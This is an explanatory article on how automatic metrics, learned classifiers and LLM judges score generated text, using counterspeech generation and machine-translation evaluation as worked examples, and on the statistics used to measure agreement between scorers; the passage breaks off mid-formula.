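# Agreement between automatic text metrics and learned judges when scoring generated text

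## The texts, the scorers and one results table

Text generation is the automatic production of written language, such as summaries, translations, or replies in a conversation. Researchers who build text generators need to know which of two programs writes better. Reading thousands of outputs is slow and expensive, so they mostly use scorers, which are automatic procedures that take a generated text and return a number. Some scorers count the words that the text shares with a human-written answer, some compare meanings, and some are trained models that rate a property such as rudeness. Papers often report several scorers in one table, and these can disagree about which system is best. Anyone who uses the table to make a decision needs to know how far the scorers agree and what a disagreement between them means.

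Counterspeech is convenient for comparing these scorers because researchers use all of them on it together. It is a reply, such as a comment under a post, that opposes or defuses a hateful message. People want machines to draft these replies because volunteers cannot keep up with the volume of hateful posts.

### Many good answers and no answer key

Counterspeech has no single correct answer, so acceptable replies to the same statement can have few words in common. *Intent-conditioned and Non-toxic Counterspeech Generation using Multi-Task Instruction Tuning with RLAIF* (Hengle, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) prints several replies from its dataset to a statement that calls Roma people thieves. One reply, 62 words long, explains that crime exists in every society and that it is unfair to blame a whole community for the acts of a few. Another is six words long: "Respect and understanding should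 prevail instead." Both are acceptable, but the only words they share are "respect" and "and".

Suppose a dataset holds only the long reply, and a program writes the short one. Any scorer that compares the two will give the short reply a poor mark. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Text Generation*, reviewed 257 papers and found that most datasets supply only one reference text, a human-written answer, for each input. Errors are easy to define in a classification task, but a generation task has many good answers besides the reference, and which answers are good is partly a matter of taste.

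More references would help, but less than their number suggests. The dataset of Hengle and colleagues has four replies to every hateful statement, but each is of a different type (one asks a question, one denounces, and so on). A program's denouncing reply can therefore be compared with only one reference of the same type.

### What each scorer receives

Scorers are easiest to tell apart by their input. A scorer can use only the texts it receives, so its input determines what it will miss.

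Overlap metrics count the words or word sequences that the reply shares with a reference text. BLEU is roughly the share of the reply's sequences that also occur in the reference. ROUGE, in its original form, is the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the reply. METEOR combines both directions and deducts points for scrambled order. None of these calculations include the hateful message, so they reflect whether the reply answers it only through the reply's resemblance to a reference that does. They also give no credit for a good point that isn't in the reference.

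Embedding metrics also compare two texts, but they first use a neural network to turn the words into vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar. BERTScore matches the two texts word by word, while sentence cosine similarity compares one vector per text. A paraphrase can score well on either. What a score means depends on which text the reply is compared with. In *Deconstructing Stereotypes*, Damo, Urios Alacreu and colleagues (2026) compute BERTScore between the reply and the reference, but cosine similarity between the reply and the hateful message. Their BERTScore measures how close the reply is to a human answer. Their cosine similarity is closer to a measure of whether the reply stays on topic, so a reply that endorsed the hateful message could also score well.

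Learned judges are models that score a property of the text itself, without a reference. A stance classifier estimates whether a reply supports or contests the hateful message. One such classifier comes from Project Debater, IBM's system for debating humans. *Project Debater APIs* (Bar-Haim, Kantor and colleagues, 2021) describes its inputs as an argument and a topic. Hengle and colleagues use the reply as the argument and the hateful message as the topic. Damo and colleagues try to measure the same property with a natural language inference model, which estimates whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it. Neither set-up includes a source for checking the facts in a reply.

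Argument-quality and toxicity models receive only the reply, not the hateful message it answers, so their scores cannot reflect whether the reply is relevant to that message. A well-made argument for recycling, for example, would get the same quality score whether or not it was posted under a racist message. According to Bar-Haim and colleagues, arguments with high quality scores are typically grammatical, clear and concise, and take a clear stance. Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, scores how toxic a text is from 0 to 1.

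An LLM judge is a general large language model with written instructions to rate or compare texts. It receives whatever the researcher puts in the prompt, usually the message and the reply. In *A Multi-Aspect Framework for Counter Narrative Evaluation using Large Language Models* (2024), Jones, Mo and colleagues ask for scores on five aspects without supplying a reference. They drew the aspects from the guidelines of organisations that specialise in answering hate speech. Damo and colleagues average the ratings of three models on six qualities, including factuality, specificity and safety. In principle, an LLM judge can cover everything the other scorers cover, but nobody can inspect how it arrives at a rating. Damo and colleagues concede that ratings requested in the same prompt may influence one another. The evidence that such judges are reliable on counterspeech "remains mixed", according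 to *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026).

### CoARL

Hengle and colleagues built CoARL, a counterspeech generator. It is a useful example because they published the data, the training stages, the reward formula, and results for versions with one part removed. Their results don't show how well machines write counterspeech today, because the newest models in the comparison, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, date from 2023.

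The dataset holds 3,488 hateful statements. Annotators produced four replies to each, one informative, one positive (empathetic), one questioning and one denouncing, for a total of 13,952. The test set has 740 of the statements and their 2,960 replies. Muslims are the most frequent target, with 914 statements, followed by immigrants and women. Hengle and colleagues caution that the replies may not be as good as those in datasets by trained staff of non-governmental organisations. This also matters for the scores, because these replies are the references.

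The generator itself starts from FLAN-T5 XXL, an open language model with 11 billion parameters, and training went through three stages:

1. The model learned to explain offensive statements along seven lines, such as whom the statement targets, what it implies and how the target might feel.
2. Hengle and colleagues froze those weights and trained a small set of additional ones (a LoRA adapter) to write a reply of a requested type.
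3. In a round of reinforcement learning the model wrote replies, received a combined reward for stance, argument quality and low toxicity, and shifted towards replies that earned more.

### Twelve systems, six scores

The comparison covers CoARL and eleven alternatives. Three are older counterspeech or dialogue systems. GPS generates candidate replies, removes the ungrammatical ones and selects from the rest. DialoGPT is a dialogue model that Hengle and colleagues fine-tuned for the task, and QUARC is a generator that also takes the reply type as input. The remaining eight rows come from four language models, each under two kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only instructions, while a few-shot prompt adds three examples from the training set, chosen for their similarity to the input statement. "FLAN-T5 + explanations" is the base model after only CoARL's first stage.

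The figures below come from the published conference paper. The preprint by Hengle and colleagues repeats the GPT-3.5 figures in the GPT-4 rows. The original table also has columns for ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2, cosine similarity and the accuracy of the reply type. Stance runs from −1 (the reply contests the hateful message) to 1 (the reply supports it), so lower is better. Bold marks the best value in each column.

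| System | ROUGE-L (higher is better) | METEOR (higher) | BERTScore (higher) | Stance (lower) | Argument quality (higher) | Toxicity (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | 0.151 | 0.128 | 0.856 | −0.013 | 0.679 | 0.126 |
| DialoGPT | 0.208 | 0.230 | 0.875 | −0.118 | 0.811 | 0.106 |
| QUARC | 0.191 | 0.174 | 0.874 | −0.030 | 0.790 | 0.108 |
| FLAN-T5, zero-shot | 0.157 | 0.123 | 0.859 | −0.113 | 0.710 | 0.321 |
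| FLAN-T5, few-shot | 0.158 | 0.125 | 0.869 | −0.120 | 0.705 | 0.299 |
| FLAN-T5 + explanations, zero-shot | 0.169 | 0.126 | 0.873 | −0.082 | 0.730 | 0.263 |
| FLAN-T5 + explanations, few-shot | 0.165 | 0.126 | 0.870 | −0.125 | 0.728 | 0.268 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, zero-shot | 0.181 | 0.274 | 0.856 | 0.118 | 0.898 | 0.038 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, few-shot | 0.199 | **0.293** | 0.885 | −0.045 | **0.914** | 0.043 |
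| GPT-4, zero-shot | 0.211 | 0.270 | 0.874 | 0.149 | 0.854 | **0.012** |
| GPT-4, few-shot | 0.214 | 0.267 | **0.886** | 0.148 | 0.856 | 0.013 |
| CoARL | **0.221** | 0.244 | 0.876 | **−0.130** | 0.824 | 0.067 |

ROUGE-L and METEOR compare the reply with the reference. Hengle and colleagues present BERTScore as a measure of relevance to the hateful message's topic, but do not state which text they compared the reply with. The table has no scores from an LLM judge.

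Taken at face value, the scores place CoARL nearest to human wording and make it the firmest in opposing the hateful message. The GPT models argue better and are more polite, but they oppose the message less, and GPT-4's stance score even indicates a slight lean towards it. On this reading, CoARL is the system that really counters hate speech. Hengle and colleagues accept much of this reading. They take CoARL's lead over GPT-4 on stance as a sign that it counters hate speech effectively, and they call its toxicity comparable, although 0.067 is more than five times GPT-4's figure.

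Several rows are hard to reconcile with that interpretation. Plain FLAN-T5 with three examples in the prompt reaches −0.120 on stance, almost level with CoARL, without any training on counterspeech. GPT-3.5 moves from 0.118 to −0.045 when its prompt gains three examples. The examples may have changed the form of the replies, and the stance classifier may respond to form. That seems at least as plausible as a shift from mild sympathy with hate speech to opposition. Even the two overlap metrics disagree about few-shot GPT-3.5, which comes first on METEOR and fifth on ROUGE-L. CoARL also has an advantage over the other systems because its training used close copies of the table's stance and quality models as rewards.

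### How common such tables are

Such tables are common in the field. The counterspeech benchmark *CrowdCounter* (2024) reports BLEURT, a trained metric that compares a text with a reference, alongside scores for argument, counterspeech and toxicity. No model scores best on every measure, and *CrowdCounter* recommends choosing a model by the quality that matters most.

Scorers still conflict on text from newer generators. In one comparison by Damo and colleagues, a Llama model wrote English replies, first from the hateful message alone and then with a description of the stereotype behind it. The description raised METEOR from 0.173 to 0.203 and the probability of contradicting the message from 0.153 to 0.494, while BERTScore fell from 0.859 to 0.849. Damo and colleagues attribute the drop to the new replies being more original and so further from the reference. That may be right, but METEOR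 rose even though it uses the same reference.

In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) examined how researchers evaluate generated text. They used three language models to extract evaluation details from 14,171 papers at four conferences between 2020 and 2025, and a fourth to correct the results. They then analysed the 3,334 papers on the thirty most common generation tasks. About 95 per cent of these used automatic metrics. The share using LLM judges rose from under 1 per cent before 2023 to 46 per cent in 2025, while the share using human evaluation fell from 51 to 43 per cent. If 95 per cent of the 2025 papers used automatic metrics, at least 41 per cent used both an LLM judge and other automatic scores. Human annotators who checked 110 papers agreed with the extracted details 95 per cent of the time about LLM judges but only 75 per cent about automatic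 metrics, mostly because the models had included papers that were not about generation. Later filtering removed many of those papers.

Researchers mostly use new scorers alongside the old ones instead of replacing them, a habit that Yang and colleagues call metric inertia. BLEU still appeared in 62 per cent of translation papers in 2025, down from 89 per cent in 2020.

Papers often don't state what the columns in their results tables are supposed to measure. Yang and colleagues took 50 papers with 183 mentions of metrics, and two annotators looked for the quality that each metric was meant to capture. The annotators agreed that the paper named one in 21 per cent of cases, but never for METEOR or BERTScore. Hengle and colleagues are in the minority because they assign every metric to a named quality. Of the 679 papers with an LLM judge, only 254 compared its ratings with human ones.

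## How agreement between two scorers is measured

A reader can compare the columns of the CoARL table by eye, but showing that two scorers agree requires a statistic. Researchers use several, and the same two scorers can agree perfectly on one and do worse than chance on another. Researchers calculate each statistic the same way whether a scorer is a metric, a model or a panel of people.

### Five statistics and a small example

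Suppose two scorers rate the same texts, and text i gets the score xᵢ from one and yᵢ from the other. Pearson correlation measures how close the points (xᵢ, yᵢ) lie to a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here x̄ and ȳ are the two scorers' averages. The result ranges from −1 to 1. It stays the same if one scorer adds two points to every score or uses a scale ten times as wide, so it doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient. A curved relationship lowers it, even if both scorers rank the texts in the same order, and a single text with extreme scores can dominate it.

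Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation calculated on ranks instead of scores, with tied texts each given the average of their ranks. It measures how closely two scorers agree on the order of the texts, regardless of how far apart the scores are.

Kendall's τ also measures order, but it does so by comparing pairs of texts. A pair is concordant if both scorers prefer the same text and discordant if they prefer different ones. With C concordant and D discordant pairs and no ties, τ = (C − D) / (C + D). Pairwise accuracy, C / (C + D), gives the same information on a scale from 0 to 1. A τ of 0.6 corresponds to an accuracy of 0.8, meaning that the scorers agree on 80 per cent of pairs. Both measures give every pair equal weight, however small or large the difference between the two texts' scores.

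Cohen's kappa measures exact matches, corrected for luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of texts on which the two ratings are identical, and pₑ is the share expected to match if each scorer assigned its ratings at random in the same proportions. In unweighted kappa, a 4 and a 5 count as the same amount of disagreement as a 1 and a 5. Kappa also requires both scorers to use the same categories, so it can't be computed between ROUGE and a toxicity score.

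Suppose an expert rates five replies 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and a judge rates them 3, 3, 4, 4, 5. The judge is always two points higher, so Pearson and Spearman correlation are both 1. But no ratings match, so pₒ is 0. The only rating both use is 3, which makes up a fifth of the expert's ratings and two fifths of the judge's, so pₑ = 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. Kappa is (0 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.08), or about −0.09. Quadratically weighted kappa, a common variant that gives partial credit for near misses, is 0.22.

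This judge is as good as the expert for picking the best of the five replies. But a moderator who posts every reply rated 3 or higher would post all five using the judge's ratings and only one using the expert's. LLM judges can show a milder form of this pattern, with moderate rank correlation and low kappa.

### Agreement on texts and agreement on systems

Item-level agreement is how far two scorers agree on which individual texts are better, and system-level agreement is how far their average scores agree on which systems are better. One can be positive while the other is negative, as in this invented dataset. Three systems each answer three hateful messages, and each cell gives the scores from scorer X and scorer Y.

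| | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 3, 1 | 6, 4 | 9, 7 | 6, 4 |
| System B | 2, 2 | 5, 5 | 8, 8 | 5, 5 |
| System C | 1, 3 | 4, 6 | 7, 9 | 4, 6 |

Over the nine replies the Pearson correlation is 0.8. Over the three system averages it is −1.

*Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) lists three ways to calculate item-level agreement. Pooling all the texts gives the 0.8 above. Comparing the outputs for each input separately and averaging the results gives −1 here, and doing the same for each system gives 1. The pooled figure is high because both scorers gave high scores to the replies to message 3 and low scores to the replies to message 1. Within each message, however, the scorers rank the replies in opposite orders, as can happen with accuracy and fluency in translation. The per-input figure is therefore the relevant one for choosing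 between replies to the same message.

Pooling can overrate a scorer that has no access to the texts it rates. DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, compared 26 scorers with expert ratings of English–German translations. One was a dummy that received only the English original, so it gave every translation of a passage the same score. With all translations pooled, the dummy ranked 13th on Pearson correlation, ahead of BERTScore and BLEU, presumably because it had learned which passages are hard to translate. It tied for last on the statistics that compare translations of the same passage.

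Agreement measured per input can differ from agreement measured on system averages, because averages depend on the size of the differences. Suppose one scorer puts system A ahead of system B by one point on two messages and behind by five on the third, while another puts A ahead by one point on all three. They agree on which system did better on two of the three messages, but B has the higher average under the first scorer and A under the second.

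System-level agreement is usually higher than item-level agreement, because random errors on single texts cancel out in an average. A scorer's rank can also differ widely between the two levels. WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, runs a competition in which the organisers compare automatic scorers with human ratings. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4.1, prompted as a judge, shared first place at system level but ranked 18th at item level. YiSi-1, an embedding metric from 2019, ranked fourth at system level and first at item level.

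### Ties and constant scores

The simple formula for Kendall's τ leaves out ties, which are common when the generators are good. In English–German data from WMT's 2022 competition, experts gave equal scores to 53 per cent of pairs of translations of the same text, mostly because neither contained an error. Automatic scorers differ widely in how often they produce ties. Deutsch and colleagues found that Metric-X, a regression model that outputs decimals, tied 0.7 per cent of these pairs, while GPT-4, prompted for a rating, tied 70 per cent.

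Versions of τ differ in how they handle ties. The usual one, τ-b, is (C − D) / √[(C + D + Tₓ)(C + D + Tᵧ)], where Tₓ counts the pairs tied only by the first scorer and Tᵧ those tied only by the second. Another version, which WMT used for years, counts a tie by the automatic scorer as an error whenever the humans had a preference. On the same data, GPT-4 came first under τ-b and 15th of 18 under the WMT version.

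No version in use gave credit for recognising that two translations were equally good. Deutsch and colleagues therefore proposed a pairwise accuracy that does:

accuracy = (C + Tₓᵧ) / (all pairs)

Tₓᵧ is the number of pairs that both scorers tie. Their example uses human scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. A scorer that returns 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 gets one of the fifteen pairs wrong, and one that returns 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 misses all six ties. The two get almost the same τ-b, 0.78 and 0.77, but their scores under the new accuracy are 0.93 and 0.60.

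This would unfairly penalise scorers like Metric-X, which almost never give two texts the same score. Deutsch and colleagues therefore add tie calibration, which treats any difference below a threshold as a tie and picks the threshold that gives the scorer its highest accuracy on the test data. The resulting threshold is specific to that dataset. One fitted to the 2021 Chinese–English ratings, where 23 per cent of pairs were tied, worked poorly on the 2022 ratings, where 41 per cent were tied.

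When a scorer gives every text the same score, the correlation is undefined because the formulas divide zero by zero. Researchers who calculate correlations per input drop the undefined inputs from the average, so tied scores on difficult inputs can raise a scorer's average. When Deutsch and colleagues rounded Metric-X's scores into a few coarse bins, its average τ-b rose by a wide margin because many difficult inputs had only tied scores and were dropped. The same problem had already distorted a ranking unintentionally: MaTESe, a scorer that marks errors, beat Metric-X on average τ-b, but its average covered 773 source texts and Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the same 773 texts, Metric-X led by 0.296 to 0.281.

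Tie-aware accuracy is always defined, but its baseline is easy to misjudge. On the English–German data, a constant scorer, which ties every pair, reaches 0.534 because that is the share of tied pairs in the data. The best real scorer reached 0.605. Tie-aware accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the constant scorer's result.

### Few systems, similar systems and resampled inputs

A system-level correlation has only one data point per system. In the twelve rows of the CoARL table, the Spearman correlation between ROUGE-L and METEOR is 0.70. A standard approximation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.9, so the relationship could be weak or the metrics could be nearly interchangeable. Even this interval is too narrow, because it assumes the twelve systems are unrelated, and four of them are variants of FLAN-T5. Those four score low on both metrics, and without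 them the correlation is 0.21.

One very bad system can also raise the correlation between two scorers. Suppose one scorer gives four systems 9, 10, 9 and 10, and another gives them 9, 9, 10 and 10. The Pearson correlation is 0. Adding a fifth system that gets 1 from both raises it to 0.98, even though the scores for the first four are still uncorrelated.

Using ranks reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since the Spearman correlation in the same example rises from 0 to 0.56. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (Eigler, Libovický and Hurych, 2026) reports a real case. It ranks a set of automatic scorers twice, once by their agreement with human ratings and once by how well they detected damage that a language model had deliberately done to good texts. The two rankings correlated at 0.79 to 0.95 for Czech–Ukrainian translation, depending on the model and prompt, but at only 0.28 to 0.49 for English–Czech.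 The paper attributes part of the higher Czech–Ukrainian correlation to a software fault. ROUGE's default settings discard Cyrillic letters, which made its scores obviously poor and the set of scorers easier to rank.

Researchers use the bootstrap to show how much an agreement figure depends on the particular inputs. They draw inputs at random, with replacement, until they have as many as in the original set, then recalculate the statistic. They repeat this a thousand times or more, and the middle 95 per cent of the results forms the confidence interval. Each draw must include every system's output for the chosen input, because sixteen summaries of one article, for example, share that article's difficulties. Drawing them separately would usually make the interval too narrow. The systems stay the same in every resample, so the interval doesn't reflect how the figure might change with different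 systems.

### What translation evaluations now use

Pairwise accuracy is less reliable for nearly identical systems, because their order is close to random. The WMT organisers now use soft pairwise accuracy at system level. For each pair of systems, they calculate one p-value from the human scores and another from the automatic scores. Each p-value is the probability of seeing a lead for the first system at least as large as the observed one if the two systems were equally good. The scorer's soft pairwise accuracy is 1 minus the absolute difference between the two p-values, averaged over all pairs. If the humans' p-value is 0.45 and the scorer's is 0.55, ordinary accuracy counts a full error, while the soft version gives 0.9. In the 2025 competition, the two versions gave similar scores, but Lavie and colleagues could separate the scorers into 20 ranks with the soft version and only 10 with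 the ordinary one.

They also dealt with near-duplicates before collecting ratings, by having people rate only the half of the inputs on which the systems' translations differed most. This saves effort, but the results describe agreement on texts chosen for their differences.

At item level, the 2025 competition used tie-calibrated accuracy, calculated separately for each input. The 2026 edition switched to Pairwise Difference Pearson, a statistic from DiIanni and Deutsch, according to the Tencent Hunyuan Team's *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family of translation models. The statistic takes every pair of translations of the same text, finds the difference between their scores under each scorer, and calculates a single Pearson correlation over all these differences. Like the 2025 method, it compares only translations of the same input, but large differences count for more than small ones.

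DiIanni and Deutsch argue for this with a second dummy scorer, which was given only the translation, not the original. It could detect clumsy wording but not mistranslations. Tie-aware accuracy ranked it 6th of 26, while the new statistic ranked it 16th. The new statistic is also more sensitive to a single extreme score. This is a reasonable trade-off for translation, where an expert penalises a major error five times as heavily as a minor one, and extreme scores are easy to find and inspect.

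The way people give their ratings has changed too. According to WMT (2026), the task description for that year's competition, the organisers planned to show raters three systems' outputs at once, which should make ratings of the same input easier to compare. IWSLT, a conference on spoken-language translation, uses both soft pairwise accuracy and the older τ-b in its *Speech Translation Metrics track*. Item-level figures can't be compared across these evaluations.

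### Agreement with which humans?

All these statistics take the human scores as given. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, shows how much measured agreement depends on who gave those scores. The study uses SummEval, a dataset of 1,600 summaries produced by 16 systems from the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and the dataset reports the two groups' ratings separately.

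Narayanan had one LLM judge, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, score all the summaries, and correlated its scores with each panel's average. The correlation was between 0.43 and 0.61 with the experts, depending on the quality being scored, and between 0.03 and 0.07 with the crowdworkers. Whether the judge appears fairly well validated or not worth using therefore depends on which panel's results a paper reports.

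The crowdworkers agreed with one another, which suggests they were not clicking at random. A single crowdworker's ratings correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four. Researchers can use figures like these to estimate a panel's reliability, meaning how closely a second panel of the same kind would reproduce its averages. For coherence, reliability was 0.79 for the three experts and 0.83 for the five crowdworkers. The square root of the reliability, about 0.9 for both panels, is the highest correlation expected even for a perfect judge. Researchers sometimes divide a judge's correlation by this maximum to correct for noisy raters. Here, that would raise the judge's correlation with the crowdworkers on coherence from 0.030 to 0.033.

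A weak judge doesn't explain the gap either, because the experts' averages predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did, at 0.01 to 0.07. When Narayanan tried six sizes of the same model, average agreement with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest to 0.55 for the largest, but agreement with the crowd never exceeded 0.05.

The two panels turn out to have responded to different things. Narayanan shows this with η², the share of the variance in a set of scores that lies between groups:

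η² = Σ n_g(x̄_g − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Here x̄_g is the average of group g and n_g is the number of texts in it. In the invented table above, differences between messages account for 90 per cent of scorer X's variance and differences between systems for 10 per cent. In SummEval, the system that wrote the summary accounts for 18 to 34 per cent of the variance in the experts' ratings, but only about 1 per cent in the crowdworkers' ratings, which is what random numbers would give with 16 groups. The source article accounts for 11 to 16 per cent of the variance in the crowdworkers' ratings, compared with about 6 per cent expected by chance. The crowdworkers seem to have reacted to something that all summaries of an article have in common, perhaps the story itself. Although their ratings are consistent, they are useless for deciding which system summarises better.

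This makes η² an easy check to run on any panel or judge before using it to rank systems, but it can only rule scorers out. Summary length also differs between systems, with an η² of 0.34, so a program that only counted words would pass as easily as the experts.

The study covers one dataset, one family of models and one prompt. Both panels got the same instructions, but the experts rated in two rounds and could see one another's first-round scores in the second, while the crowdworkers rated once and anonymously. The experts' agreement among themselves, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected coefficient for several raters), was lower than the crowdworkers' in the first round, at 0.41 against 0.49, but rose to 0.71 after the second. So the gap may come from the procedure as much as from the people, and Narayanan does not claim that either panel is right. The test is hard to repeat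 elsewhere because, of the 13 datasets Narayanan examined, only SummEval had what an item-level comparison of two panels requires.

A counterspeech panel could be drawn from, for example, staff of anti-hate organisations, members of the targeted group, or ordinary users who come across the exchange. Narayanan's results give no reason to expect a judge validated against one of these panels to agree with the others.

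### Reliability, agreement and validity

The crowd panel was reliable, but it was not a valid way to compare systems because it did not measure the quality of interest. LLM judges can also be reliable without being valid. *Hy-MT3* describes a test in which the developers' own LLM judge scored 651 translations ten times each. The judge's ten scores for a translation had an average standard deviation of 3.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a spread of 15.6 points among ten professional annotators. The paper calls the judge "far more consistent" than people, but this compares one model's repeatability with disagreement among ten people. The judge agreed with experts about which of two translations was better in 59.9 per cent of cases, compared with an average of 54.7 per cent for the annotators, although three of the ten annotators did better than the judge.

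Agreement between two automatic scorers is weaker evidence still, because they can make the same mistake. For example, two argument-quality models would probably both overrate well-written replies that are off topic, because neither takes the hateful message as input. Their scores on such replies could have a correlation close to 1 even though both are wrong about whether the replies counter the message. Agreement may also reflect a shared origin if a scorer has the same architecture or training data as the model that produced the test texts, a concern Eigler and colleagues call circularity. Two scorers with different inputs and different training are less likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is stronger evidence.

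Low agreement is also ambiguous. ROUGE and a toxicity classifier may be uncorrelated because one of them is inaccurate, or because both work but measure different properties, similarity to a reference and politeness. Distinguishing these cases takes more than the correlation. It requires ratings of each property from people who have seen both the hateful message and the reply.

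## Word-overlap and embedding-similarity metrics

Overlap and embedding metrics measure how similar two texts are, and each formula defines similarity differently. A small invented example shows how. Suppose a hateful message claims that "Immigrants take jobs from local workers", and the dataset's reference reply is "Immigrants do not take jobs from local workers". Three programs answer the message:

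- "Immigrants do take jobs from local workers" repeats the claim.
- "Local workers do not take jobs from immigrants" denies something the message never claimed.
- "Newcomers often create work for everyone nearby" is the only real rebuttal.

### Counting shared words

ROUGE-N counts the n-grams, or sequences of n consecutive words, that the two texts share. Each n-gram in the reference can match only once.

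precision P = matches / n-grams in the reply

recall R = matches / n-grams in the reference

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

ROUGE originally measured only recall, but many papers now report F1, which also penalises padding. All seven words of the first reply occur in the eight-word reference, so for single words (ROUGE-1), precision is 7/7, recall is 7/8 and F1 is 0.93. For word pairs (ROUGE-2), the reply has six pairs, the reference has seven, and five match, so precision is 5/6, recall is 5/7 and F1 is 0.77.

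ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Precision is the length of this subsequence divided by the length of the reply, and recall is its length divided by the length of the reference. The first reply is the reference minus one word, so its ROUGE-L is also 0.93. The second reply contains all eight words of the reference and gets a perfect ROUGE-1, but its longest common subsequence with the reference is "do not take jobs from", so its ROUGE-L is 5/8, or 0.63.

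BLEU comes from machine translation and uses only precision, for sequences of one to four words:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of the reply's n-grams that match. Precision alone would favour very short replies, so BP, the brevity penalty, lowers the score of any reply shorter than the reference. For a reply of c words and a reference of r words, BP is e^(1 − r/c) if the reply is shorter and 1 otherwise. The first reply has precisions of 7/7, 5/6, 3/5 and 2/4 and a brevity penalty of 0.87, which gives a BLEU of 0.61.

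If no four-word sequence matches, p₄ is zero and so is the whole product, even for a sensible reply such as "Immigrants rarely take jobs from locals". To avoid this, BLEU adds up the matches over the whole test set before dividing, and sentence-level versions use smoothing, which replaces the zeros with small values.

METEOR pairs up single words and accepts shared stems and listed synonyms as well as exact matches. Its original formula is:

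METEOR = [10PR / (R + 9P)] × [1 − 0.5 × (chunks / matches)³]

A chunk is a run of matched words that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts. The first reply has two chunks, one on each side of the missing "not", and scores 0.88. Later versions of METEOR use different weights.

| Reply | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants do take jobs from local workers | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
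| Local workers do not take jobs from immigrants | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Newcomers often create work for everyone nearby | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rebuttal scores lowest on every metric. METEOR might give it a few points if its synonym list pairs "work" with "jobs". The formulas treat "not" like any other word. Dropping "local" from the reference instead of "not" would produce the same ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L of 0.93, although the reply would still deny the claim.

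METEOR's first factor gives recall nine times the weight of precision, so extra words in a reply lower the score only slightly. Suppose the reference has 20 words. A 20-word reply that shares eight of them gets 0.40 on both F1 and METEOR's first factor. A 40-word reply that shares ten gets 0.33 on F1 but 0.45 on METEOR's first factor. In the CoARL table, few-shot GPT-3.5 came first on METEOR but only fifth on ROUGE-L. The weight on recall may explain this difference if GPT-3.5's replies were longer than the references, as chat models' replies often are.

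### BERTScore and its narrow range

Embedding metrics are meant to give credit for paraphrases. In *BERTScore*, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) illustrate why this is needed. For the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU and METEOR both score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars".

BERTScore first splits both texts into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A language model turns each token into a vector that depends on the surrounding words, so "work" gets different vectors in "create work" and "work of art". Each token is then matched with the most similar token in the other text, even if another token already has the same partner. This is called greedy matching. For a reference x and a reply y:

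R = average over the tokens of x of [highest cosine similarity to any token of y]

P = average over the tokens of y of [highest cosine similarity to any token of x]

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is u·v / (|u| × |v|). It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Averaging reduces the influence of small words that matter. Suppose, with invented values, that the seven words the first reply shares with the reference each match at 0.98, and the best match for "not" scores 0.85. Recall is then 0.96 and F1 is 0.97. In a 40-word reply, a missing "not" would affect the score even less. BERTScore can optionally give rare words more weight, but this further reduces the influence of "not" because it is common.

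Cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1, but the BERTScores in the CoARL table all lie between 0.856 and 0.886. Raw scores are high because the embedding vectors tend to point in similar directions, so even unrelated words have a high similarity. Zhang and colleagues suggest this comes from the geometry the models learn. BERTScore also matches each token with the most similar token in the other text, which raises the score further.

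Zhang and colleagues therefore offer a rescaled version, (score − b) / (1 − b), where the baseline b is the average score of a million pairs of random sentences. The documentation for *bert-score 0.3.13* gives an English example in which an F1 of 0.959 becomes 0.759. This implies that two unrelated English sentences score about 0.83 on average before rescaling.

If Hengle and colleagues used the same default model, their range of 0.856 to 0.886 corresponds to about 0.15 to 0.32 after rescaling, with CoARL at 0.27 and few-shot GPT-4 at 0.32. All of these replies score much closer to random pairs than to copies of the reference, which is hard to see from the raw figures. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the systems or any correlation. It also doesn't show whether a gap is larger than chance, which would require the scores of the individual replies.

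Sentence cosine similarity compares texts using a single vector for each. Its scores depend heavily on what the encoder, the model that produces the vectors, learned to treat as similar.

### How much of the score is wording

If embedding metrics measured only meaning, two texts with the same meaning would score equally well whatever words they used. Kaster, Zhao and Eger (2021), in *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors*, tested this with a regression:

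metric score = α × meaning + β × syntax + γ × overlap + δ × morphology + error

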